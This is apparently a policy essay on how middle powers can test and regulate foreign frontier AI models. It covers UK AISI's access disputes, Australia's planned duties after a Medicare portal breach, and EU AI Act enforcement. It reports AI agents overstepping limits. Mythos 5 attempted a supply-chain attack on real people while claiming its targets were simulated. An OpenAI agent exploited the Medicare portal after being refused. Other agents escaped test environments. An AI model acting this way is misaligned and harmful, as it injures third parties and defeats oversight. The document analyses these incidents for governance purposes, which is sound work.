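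But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report as commercially sensitive. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full version, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026, while accepting that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee was therefore refused information that Anthropic had let METR, an American evaluator, see. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

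Testers who have the weights can go further, such as by retraining the model to stop refusing, and can repeat any test years later. In practice this means testing open-weight models, most importantly the Chinese ones. AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government without access to any American laboratory could therefore still learn roughly what frontier models could do, at least in hacking, about half a year after their release.

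Testers who have a model's weights still need the other kinds of access, because the weights don't include the developer's incident reports or show how well the filters and monitoring around a hosted model work.

| Access | What testers can find out | What they still can't |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Whether safeguards stop an ordinary customer | Whether a failure reflects refusal or lack of skill |
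| Safeguards removed | The least that the model can do | How well the public version resists misuse, or how the company made the model |
| Internal records | What went wrong inside the company, and how far AI speeds up its research | Whatever the company redacts or never wrote down |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and how it behaves after retraining | What happened during training, and what the developer will build next |

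The timing of access matters as well as its depth, because a government that sees a model a month before release can warn the developer and prepare its own defences. AISI has also begun to look at earlier stages of development, and in October 2026 it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

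### What AISI has found

AISI found that leading models completed under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, a summary of AISI's trends report. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Such tasks can require ten years of experience. Models also outscored PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done.

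A government can use a test result to warn businesses without having any power over the company that built the model. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Within about a week of Anthropic announcing Mythos, two British ministers warned company leaders that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*).

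AISI then built harder ranges and expected one of them, Zero Energy, to withstand every model released in 2026. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run was cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, against 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

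The router error weakens these results somewhat, because the models, though they had no login details, started from a position that a real intruder would first have had to reach. The test therefore shows that they can take over a well-defended network from a foothold inside it, but not how often they could gain that foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

AISI's most unusual evidence comes from its own worst failure. In July 2026, agents that it was testing, and had given internet access, acted against real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, against people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the model's reasoning in a simulation of the incident. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid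 grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

AISI's researchers identified a flaw in a foreign company's model and checked rival models for it, work that supposedly requires a national AI industry. They also found that evaluators may dismiss an attack as a product of the test if the model justifies it by claiming that the victims aren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault anyway.

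The incident also shows that testing can do harm when testers make mistakes. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, after restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. Any country that starts testing agents will need similar precautions from the start.

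AISI can check developers' claims for itself. To play a meaningful part in governance, it also needs developers to sometimes change something as a result. That has happened at least once. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed some of the weaknesses AISI had found in its safeguards against biological misuse. AISI's influence on bigger decisions is harder to judge. According to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and that the model came out with stricter safeguards against riskier cyber requests. OpenAI may have planned those safeguards anyway. AISI had no power to delay the release, and published its results about two weeks afterwards.

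Its influence on the British government is clearer. In late November it warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee when he called for an international agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

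### The access dispute of autumn 2026

All this work on closed models depends on voluntary agreements with their developers, which seemed secure in the first half of 2026. In May, a minister told Parliament that AISI was one of the few laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. On 16 June, days after the US export-control order that led to the June withdrawal, another minister told the Lords that AISI had been one of only "a handful" of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

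On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a set of approved American organisations, but not for AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic presented the model as its most advanced for biology and cyber security, the two fields in which AISI most wants to test. British officials feared that the exclusion might become permanent, and some suspected that the US government had asked for it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani outlet's summary of a Financial Times report. Nobody had confirmed this suspicion, and Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

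OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model at the time, before the public release in the same few days. So American companies were not yet all refusing British testers. AISI was also in a weak position to complain, because its riskiest cyber tests were still on hold after the July incident and it could not have run them that month even with access to Mythos 5.1.

Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September that his parliamentary committee had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and still had no workable date. In a later letter to Byrne, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, de Zoete confirmed the testing of GPT-6 Astra and said that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access" to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI was in daily conversation with its industry partners,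 including Anthropic.

The dispute widened on 24 September, two days after both companies had released further models. Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That seems inconsistent with AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable, and to GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before, unless American testers had finished with those models unusually quickly. The request was formally for a delay rather than a ban, but pre-release testing loses much of its value if the delay lasts until the release.

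By then, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had invited the companies to give evidence, and one of its proposed questions was whether pre-release testing should be compulsory (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). The government relied on diplomacy. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan later described weeks of talks with American officials and the laboratories, including at a gathering of developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly in New York.

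By 11 October The Telegraph was reporting that the White House had reversed its decision (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example didn't show that their models were available again. The December results show that OpenAI's were, since AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in mid-November. Anthropic's position is less clear. In its letter to Byrne on 4 December, the company speaks warmly of its work with AISI on model safety but doesn't mention Mythos 5.1.

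When asked how long the new access would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. But he was very confident that British testing would continue.

### Did skill earn the access, or was it a favour?

An optimist about testing without an industry would say that AISI earned its access by being useful to developers. For three years they had given it their models without any law compelling them. AISI's staff, many of them formerly at OpenAI and Google, find faults that a company would prefer to learn about early. A company takes a risk when it hands over a model with its hacking safeguards disabled, and is unlikely to do so without getting something in return. The United States also has reason to want British results, since its own testing body has about an eighth of AISI's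 budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

A pessimist would point out that the White House put that access in doubt with a request, without needing a new law, and that Anthropic appears to have gone along with it. Ministers had to work to restore access, with help from the King. Few middle powers have relations with Washington strong enough to withstand such pressure, and those that do might not want to use up goodwill to see a model a few weeks early.

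Both are right, one about companies' decisions and the other about the US government's. AISI's skill gives companies a reason to let it in, and this evidently worked with OpenAI. It gives the US government much less reason to hold back when it decides that American security comes first, so the pessimist is right that the access can be revoked. A domestic AI industry wouldn't necessarily fix this. A British company that trained frontier models would give AISI at least one model that Washington couldn't easily withhold, and would give Britain something to trade for access to the others. A company well behind the frontier would offer neither. The dispute is therefore some evidence that a country needs a frontier developer, which almost nobody in Australia proposes to build, but very little evidence that it needs a smaller one.

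Having Google DeepMind nearby may have helped Britain. AISI has a research agreement with DeepMind, and the one model that Narayan could name in October was Google's. But OpenAI, an American company with no British parent or founder, also gave AISI early access, so DeepMind explains at most part of Britain's success.

### Countries with smaller developers

If a modest AI industry gave a country's testers access to foreign models, South Korea's testers should have better access than Britain's. Stanford HAI counted more notable models from South Korean developers in 2025 than from British, French and Canadian developers combined, and none from Japanese developers.

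Mythos 5.1 allows a rough comparison of all five countries, because Anthropic said that nobody outside the United States had the model. South Korea, France and Canada got no exception for having their own developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. The June order had also made no exceptions, since it applied to every foreign national. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the autumn restrictions as a block on all testing bodies outside the United States. When Washington restricts access by nationality, having a developer of that size seems to make no difference.

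A small developer could still help in normal times, but the evidence for this is thinner and comes mostly from British ministers, who have an interest in promoting their own institute. If AISI was one of a handful of organisations to see Mythos and Fable early, most other governments' testers didn't, including most of those in countries with AI companies. The law doesn't explain Britain's lead, because evaluators in Japan and Canada also work by agreement with developers. Likelier explanations are AISI's early start, its large budget and Britain's close security relationship with the United States. None of these requires a national AI company, though five countries are too few to separate their effects.

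France and Canada were test cases for whether an AI industry below the frontier is enough for a country to take part in governance. Evidence from September 2026 shows that it is not enough, at least for getting access to another country's models.

### The Australian AI Safety Institute

Australia is trying to follow Britain's example with less to build on. In November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test emerging AI capabilities and share information about risks and harms. In May 2026 Australia and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding between the new institute and AISI. The two institutes agreed to exchange insights into what AI can do, carry out joint research, develop best practice for testing and lend each other staff, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. AISI already had similar agreements with bodies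 in other major economies.

The agreement mainly offers expertise. An Australian seconded to London could learn how to build a cyber range or investigate an incident like the one in July, then apply those skills at home to any open-weight model without asking permission. The terms that ITPro lists do not include access to American companies' unreleased models. Developers give AISI access to such models under separate agreements, which presumably don't allow AISI to share it.

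Burnham made a broader offer on 30 November, when he said he was opening up AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This could be the cheapest way for Australia to get reliable test results, and it might make a large institute in Canberra unnecessary. But Australia would risk depending on two governments. If it had relied on British testers in September, it would have learned nothing from them about Mythos 5.1.

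The Australian Signals Directorate can already use the most advanced frontier models, and it gained this access without an Australian developer. It lacks information from inside the companies, however, and an incident earlier in the year shows why that matters. An OpenAI agent obtained information from an Australian government website without authorisation, as Narayan recounted in his October speech. OpenAI holds the fullest record of what its agent did, and an Australian company training its own models would have had no more right to see that record than the directorate did.

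## Regulating developers based abroad

Australia had no right to see OpenAI's records, but its parliament could create one. A state can make rules for any company that does business on its territory, and banks, airlines and drug makers have long followed the laws of countries where they have no headquarters. AI developers are harder to regulate because they can serve a country without having servers or offices there. A government therefore has to find something it controls that the developer cares about.

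### Ways to bind a foreign company

The most direct way for a government to regulate a foreign developer is to set conditions for selling models in its market, such as testing them, publishing a safety plan or letting officials inspect them. If the developer doesn't comply, the government can fine it or order local businesses to stop selling access to its models.

The threat of a fine is weaker when the country's market is small. Suppose a law allows a fine of 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. If the country supplies 20 per cent of that revenue, the fine equals about eight weeks of local sales, and the company will probably pay it and remain in the market. If the country supplies 1.5 per cent, the fine equals two years of local sales, and a company with few local assets might prefer to leave.

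A government can also regulate the developer's customers, who can't leave so easily. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to pass checks before release and again after a major model update, as Schwab and colleagues describe. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the banks it licenses to have outsiders review their AI suppliers' cyber security every year, and a bank that doesn't comply risks its licence. Such duties are fairly easy to enforce, but they don't cover a model that nobody in the country has bought.

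Reporting rules require a company to tell the government when something has gone wrong. Schwab and colleagues argue that such a rule is unenforceable unless it specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due, and what the consequence is for failing to report. If a company must report "promptly", for instance, there is no definite point at which it has broken the rule.

Criminal law doesn't depend on the market, since states commonly prosecute offences committed from abroad if the damage occurs at home. But it fits AI agents badly, because hacking offences usually require that someone intended to gain access, and a developer may not have known what its agent was doing. Even with a suitable offence, a government that wants to try a foreign executive needs the other country to extradite that person.

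### What twenty middle powers have enacted

Schwab and colleagues examined how far middle powers have used these methods. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites of twenty jurisdictions. They kept any law, guideline, strategy or bill that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that dealt with a risk specific to it. They recorded each provision in four areas: assessing serious risks; evaluating the model; prohibiting uses or abilities and watching for breaches; and reporting serious incidents.

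For each provision, the researchers recorded who has to do what, and with what legal force. Where a completed search found nothing, they recorded an absence. Language models proposed most of the entries, the researchers checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The result covers 101 instruments, 382 provisions and 205 absences. It leaves out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules.

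Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are binding law. The EU and Brazil together have 44 of these, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Eleven jurisdictions nominally cover all four areas, including France and Germany, which do so only through EU law. Five (the EU, Britain, Australia, Japan and Brazil) have more than one provision in every area, though Japan's are all non-binding.

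The gap between the number of provisions and how many are binding is widest for evaluation. The study found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which six are binding, and most of the 136 leave the checking to the organisation that built or uses the system. At most one middle power outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The study's detailed results count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as such a duty, so its abstract slightly overstates the finding when it says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has one.

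Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid an ability and 13 forbid a harmful result. A government can test for an ability before release, but it can punish misuse only after it happens. In the areas where a model could do the most damage, the study found only one prohibition on helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber abilities.

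These counts are an imperfect measure because a long statute produces more provisions than a short one, regardless of its strength. Legal form can also understate the pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A developer in San Francisco might not read it that way.

Australia has 45 provisions, the most of any jurisdiction outside the EU, but its binding ones apply only to particular sectors. Its online safety standard, for example, binds the supplier of an internet service, not the developer of the model behind it. As of July 2026, developers had no binding duty to report serious AI incidents in any sampled jurisdiction outside the EU. At that time, nobody had reported to the Australian government an incident that had happened six weeks earlier.

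### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), OpenAI was using an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

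The portal refused some of the agent's requests. The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's code and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, or left itself a way to regain access.

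Nobody noticed an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare web portal until OpenAI reviewed its models' past behaviour, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company began the review after other OpenAI agents attacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of test and training runs, and OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox that takes security tips from the public. Staff at the agency, which runs Medicare's payments, found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

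Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, during a trip to the UN General Assembly in New York. He said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and that the investigation would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said at first that the agent's contact with other Australian sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared entirely normal, but the tabled documents show that it had tried to get non-public data there.

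About 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, so only better monitoring of its agents, not a reporting deadline, would have shortened the delay. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, a delay that a reporting law could have cut to hours or days. The government itself took the last nine days to pass the news to the Prime Minister's office.

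A law copied from another country might not have covered the Medicare breach. The study of twenty jurisdictions uses the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm such as a death, a serious breach of rights, or serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. Ministers called the breach's impact minor, so it looks more like a near miss. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty anywhere to report near misses. But a near miss can be what a government most needs to hear about, because the same agent might find a hospital's records next time.

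Criminal law had no effect either. Several Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted, but the federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

### Australia's plan for mandatory duties

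The government was already planning to regulate before the breach became public (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). The breach made the policy more urgent and focused it on incident reporting.

After the breach, the Prime Minister's department led a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. These included considering compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of cyber incidents caused by agents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, and exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses. The review also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model caused harm that it had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would have to show that the company had been careless, but not that it had intended the harm.

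The government accepted all 18 recommendations but has not published the full review. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

On 10 November it announced what it would require of every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
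- identify and manage serious risks from its models
- allow independent evaluation of those models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. This would connect the people who test models with the people who can act on the results, which most middle powers have not done.

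The plan would apply to companies as well as the products they sell. This is sensible because the Medicare incident involved an internal agent that no Australian could buy, so a rule limited to models on the Australian market would not have covered it.

Most of the detail is still missing. The government has not said which companies count as frontier developers, or whether it will decide by computing power, ability, revenue or something else. It has not defined a serious risk, set the size of the penalties, decided whether directors can be personally liable, or given a starting date. It expected to announce more by the end of 2026 and to bring the standards to parliament in 2027. The reporting duty looks unfinished when set beside existing ones:

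| Reporting duty | Reports go to | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, developers of models with systemic risk | European AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| South Korea, financial companies (voluntary) | Financial supervisor | AI incident that could threaten the financial system | Immediately | None |
| Brazil, courts using generative AI | Judicial authorities | Adverse event | 72 hours | Corrective action |
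| Australia, frontier companies (planned) | Australian Government | Undecided | "Rapidly" | "Significant penalties", amount undecided |

Legislators also have to decide what the government may do with a report. If a company can be fined for what it reports, it has a reason to look less hard for problems, and in the Medicare case only OpenAI's own search revealed the breach. The parliamentary committee proposes "limited use" protection. Piper Alderman explains that regulators could not use the information in a compulsory report to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. The government has agreed to explore this protection, but its November announcement doesn't mention it.

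Independent evaluation will probably cause the most argument. The law has to specify how much of a company's systems an evaluator may see and what the company may withhold as commercially sensitive. Britain's AISI depends on voluntary agreements, so an enforceable right to test would give the Australian institute a stronger legal position than its much larger British counterpart. That right would not settle what happens if the US government tells a company to refuse testing.

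Ministers are also dealing with weaknesses in the government's own systems, which no foreign company controls. According to iTnews, the Department of Home Affairs has ordered a stocktake of these systems by March 2027 to find configuration faults that agents could exploit. This may protect Australians sooner than the new law, because an old portal that one company's agent can break into is open to every other agent too.

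### The EU's enforcement powers

The EU already has what Australia is planning. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by simulated attack, to assess and reduce the risks, to keep the models secure and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties and the enforcement powers do not depend on where the developer has its headquarters.

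The threat of fines may already be prompting companies to disclose more. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), OpenAI had filed a serious incident report by early September that the Act may not have required. This is thin evidence, from the blog of a firm that sells compliance training. But it would make sense for a company to report doubtful cases to a body that can fine it. Australia could not impose a fine, and it received an email to a public inbox.

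The Commission has not yet used its strongest powers in a way that shows whether they work. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Those cases would test the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, since a company could argue that the exemption covers an agent that escapes during testing.

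Staffing is another weakness. Schwab and colleagues cite research that finds the AI Office under-resourced for its mandate, which could leave developers to take the lead in deciding what compliance means. The office has hired outside help, including the American evaluator METR, which advises it on how to assess the risk of losing control of a model. The EU therefore hired some of its expertise from abroad despite having a huge market, binding law and a developer of its own, Mistral. This counts against the idea that a market and a legal system are enough. It also suggests that expertise need not come from a domestic developer.

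### Whether rules from abroad can change frontier models

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers can't shape frontier development and should stop trying. He doesn't dispute that the need for access to a vital market can in principle force a developer to change how it builds its models. His objection is political. If a European rule becomes a real burden, he expects the developer to call in the US administration and use its own economic weight, and Europe to give way.

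He also thinks the best time for such rules has passed. He argues that they work best when mid-level officials settle them out of public view and companies build their systems around them before anyone powerful objects. The EU's 2018 data protection law succeeded partly for this reason. Presidents now deal with AI themselves, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies.

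Leicht also argues that safety advocates lose credibility when they urge a middle power to use its limited influence to restrain American companies. He expects its leaders to stop listening to advocates who ask it to put the world's interests ahead of its own. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety measures as European imports. Leicht would prefer advocates to help middle powers prepare for misuse and economic disruption, problems those governments can address.

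The best evidence against Leicht is the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed it, and xAI had signed the chapter on safety and security, even though the American government disliked European regulation of American technology companies. The EU has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries, and few companies would readily leave that market. Leicht himself calls the safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool".

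Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views on whether the code could also affect models sold outside Europe. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and merely write more documents for Europe, so the code changes little elsewhere. On the other, the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and a separate European model would be expensive, so signatories will take the same measures for everyone. The second view seems more plausible for dangerous abilities, because training is the costly part and a developer won't want to repeat it. It is weaker for incident reports, which a company can easily send only to Brussels, so Australia has a good reason to create its own reporting duty.

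But the signatures don't test Leicht's main prediction, which is about what happens when a rule harms a company's interests. The code largely requires companies to write down and follow safety practices that several of them already had. California's law requires some of the same things, and Leicht doubts that the EU's version adds enough to justify the effort. Meta refused to sign. It had also kept some of its models out of Europe in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, so a threat to leave part of the market is credible. The dispute over British testing in September 2026 also supports Leicht, since Anthropic appears to have put Washington's wishes ahead of a long partnership with AISI. A European order to withdraw an American model would be a much harder test than anything so far.

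Australia lacks the EU's market power. It has about 28 million people and an economy roughly a tenth the size of the EU's, so a developer would lose far less by leaving. Its land and energy give it influence mainly over companies that plan to build there. Its safest course is probably to ask for things developers can easily do, such as giving prompt notice of an incident, and to keep its evaluation rules close to those of larger markets.

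Leicht's argument about credibility fits the Australian case poorly. A government that wants to know when a foreign company's agent has broken into its health system is pursuing an ordinary national interest. Government and opposition both backed the parliamentary inquiry, so the subject does not seem to have politically isolated anyone. There is a diplomatic downside, because Washington had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children. But the government is also repairing its old systems, as Leicht recommends.

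Most other middle powers have moved closer to Leicht's position. The great majority of the rules that Schwab and colleagues found concern how people buy and use AI, not how developers make it. Leicht's criticism therefore applies mainly to the EU, and to Australia if its plan becomes law.

### Whether a home developer weakens the will to regulate

The history of the EU's AI Act suggests that a domestic developer can hinder a government that wants to make rules. The argument so far has assumed that such a developer could only help.

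In 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding duties for companies that build foundation models. In November, weeks before the negotiations were due to end, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against them. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, and argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself. Mistral, a French developer founded that spring, and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had both lobbied against strict rules for models. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it.

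The French and German governments supported the exemption to protect two young companies, but it would also have freed OpenAI and Google from binding duties in one of their largest markets.

They lost the main point, because the deal reached in December 2023 kept binding duties, with heavier ones for models above a computing threshold and lighter ones for many open models. Days later, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. All the member states nevertheless approved the Act in 2024. In February of that year, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard the French company argue for European independence.

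The two companies don't fully explain the governments' resistance. Italy signed the paper without a developer of comparable standing, and Germany had large manufacturers that wanted cheap AI and few rules. A prominent national developer gave the governments that had one an extra reason to resist and a well-connected advocate, but they might have resisted anyway.

Since then both governments have left binding rules to the EU. Schwab and colleagues found fifteen provisions in French and German domestic instruments, but no national AI statute that imposes duties on general-purpose models. In November 2025 France and Germany jointly asked for a year's delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed those rules but left the duties on model developers in force. The companies have been just as ambivalent. Mistral and Aleph Alpha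 signed the code of practice in 2025, but Mistral's chief executive also joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act.

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding rules for developers, while countries with stronger AI industries have tended to prefer voluntary ones. The pattern is suggestive, but Schwab and colleagues decline to conclude that having an AI industry makes countries less ambitious about regulation. They are right to be careful, because none of the four bills has passed and strict laws are easier to draft than to enact.

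South Korea is the main exception. Despite its relatively strong AI industry, it has passed binding duties for developers on its own initiative. But its rules for the most powerful models start at 10^26 operations of training compute, and by the study's test no Korean company had reached that level by July 2026. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, so it is more likely to cover a company like Mistral. Korea's industry may have influenced its choice of threshold, but the study gives no evidence about why legislators chose it.

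A government with no domestic AI developer to protect isn't necessarily strict. Australia had none, yet it relied on guidance for developers until 2026. Foreign investment could also create a conflict of interest similar to the one a domestic developer would create. The government hopes to gain influence over foreign developers by having them train models in Australia, but this could instead give the developers influence over the government. Once a developer has spent billions of dollars on Australian data centres, a minister deciding how large a "significant penalty" should be will have to consider local jobs.

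## Influence on international standards and agreements

A government that fears losing a developer's investment can regulate more strictly if other countries have the same rules, since the developer then gains little by investing elsewhere. Middle powers therefore have good reason to want shared standards and agreements. How much they can influence them without AI companies of their own depends partly on where negotiations take place.

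### Where countries make shared rules

Formal standards come largely from ISO and IEC, two organisations in Geneva with a joint committee on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote, so Australia's counts as much as America's. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. But small groups of experts settle most of the wording before the vote. Their employers usually pay for their time, and a large AI company can spare an engineer more easily than a university can.

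The United States deliberately works on standards before they reach the international standards bodies. Its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs a consortium in which one group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards to submit to those bodies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Whoever writes the first draft picks the definitions and structure, and everyone else must propose amendments. The consortium had more than 280 member organisations when NIST set it up in 2023, and few middle powers could assemble anything similar.

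ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have a more direct effect, because companies can use some of their standards to show that they comply with EU law. The two bodies' influence comes from the size of the EU market as well as from technical skill.

Political promises more often come from summits. Britain held the first AI safety summit in 2023, and South Korea, France and India have since hosted others. None of the four has a frontier developer. A host chooses the subject, invites the guests and usually drafts the statement. In Seoul in 2024, eleven governments agreed that their testing bodies would share information. Sixteen companies, including Canada's Cohere and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not bring below an "intolerable" level, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes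 form network*. France was less successful in February 2025, when China and dozens of other countries signed its declaration but the United States and Britain declined, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

Any G7 member can block a joint statement, because all members must agree to it. In May 2026 the French minister Anne Le Hénanff, whose country held the presidency, described the United States' acceptance of the need to discuss AI safety at all as progress, according to Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026). She then proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States would not join the other six members and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), a summary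 of a Politico Europe report. After a ministers' meeting on 20 October, France could publish only a chair's statement, which mentions the group as an option, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (2026).

Every state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the assembly can't impose rules on developers. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China each have a veto. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, nevertheless proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Framework conventions usually set general duties and leave the details to later agreements.

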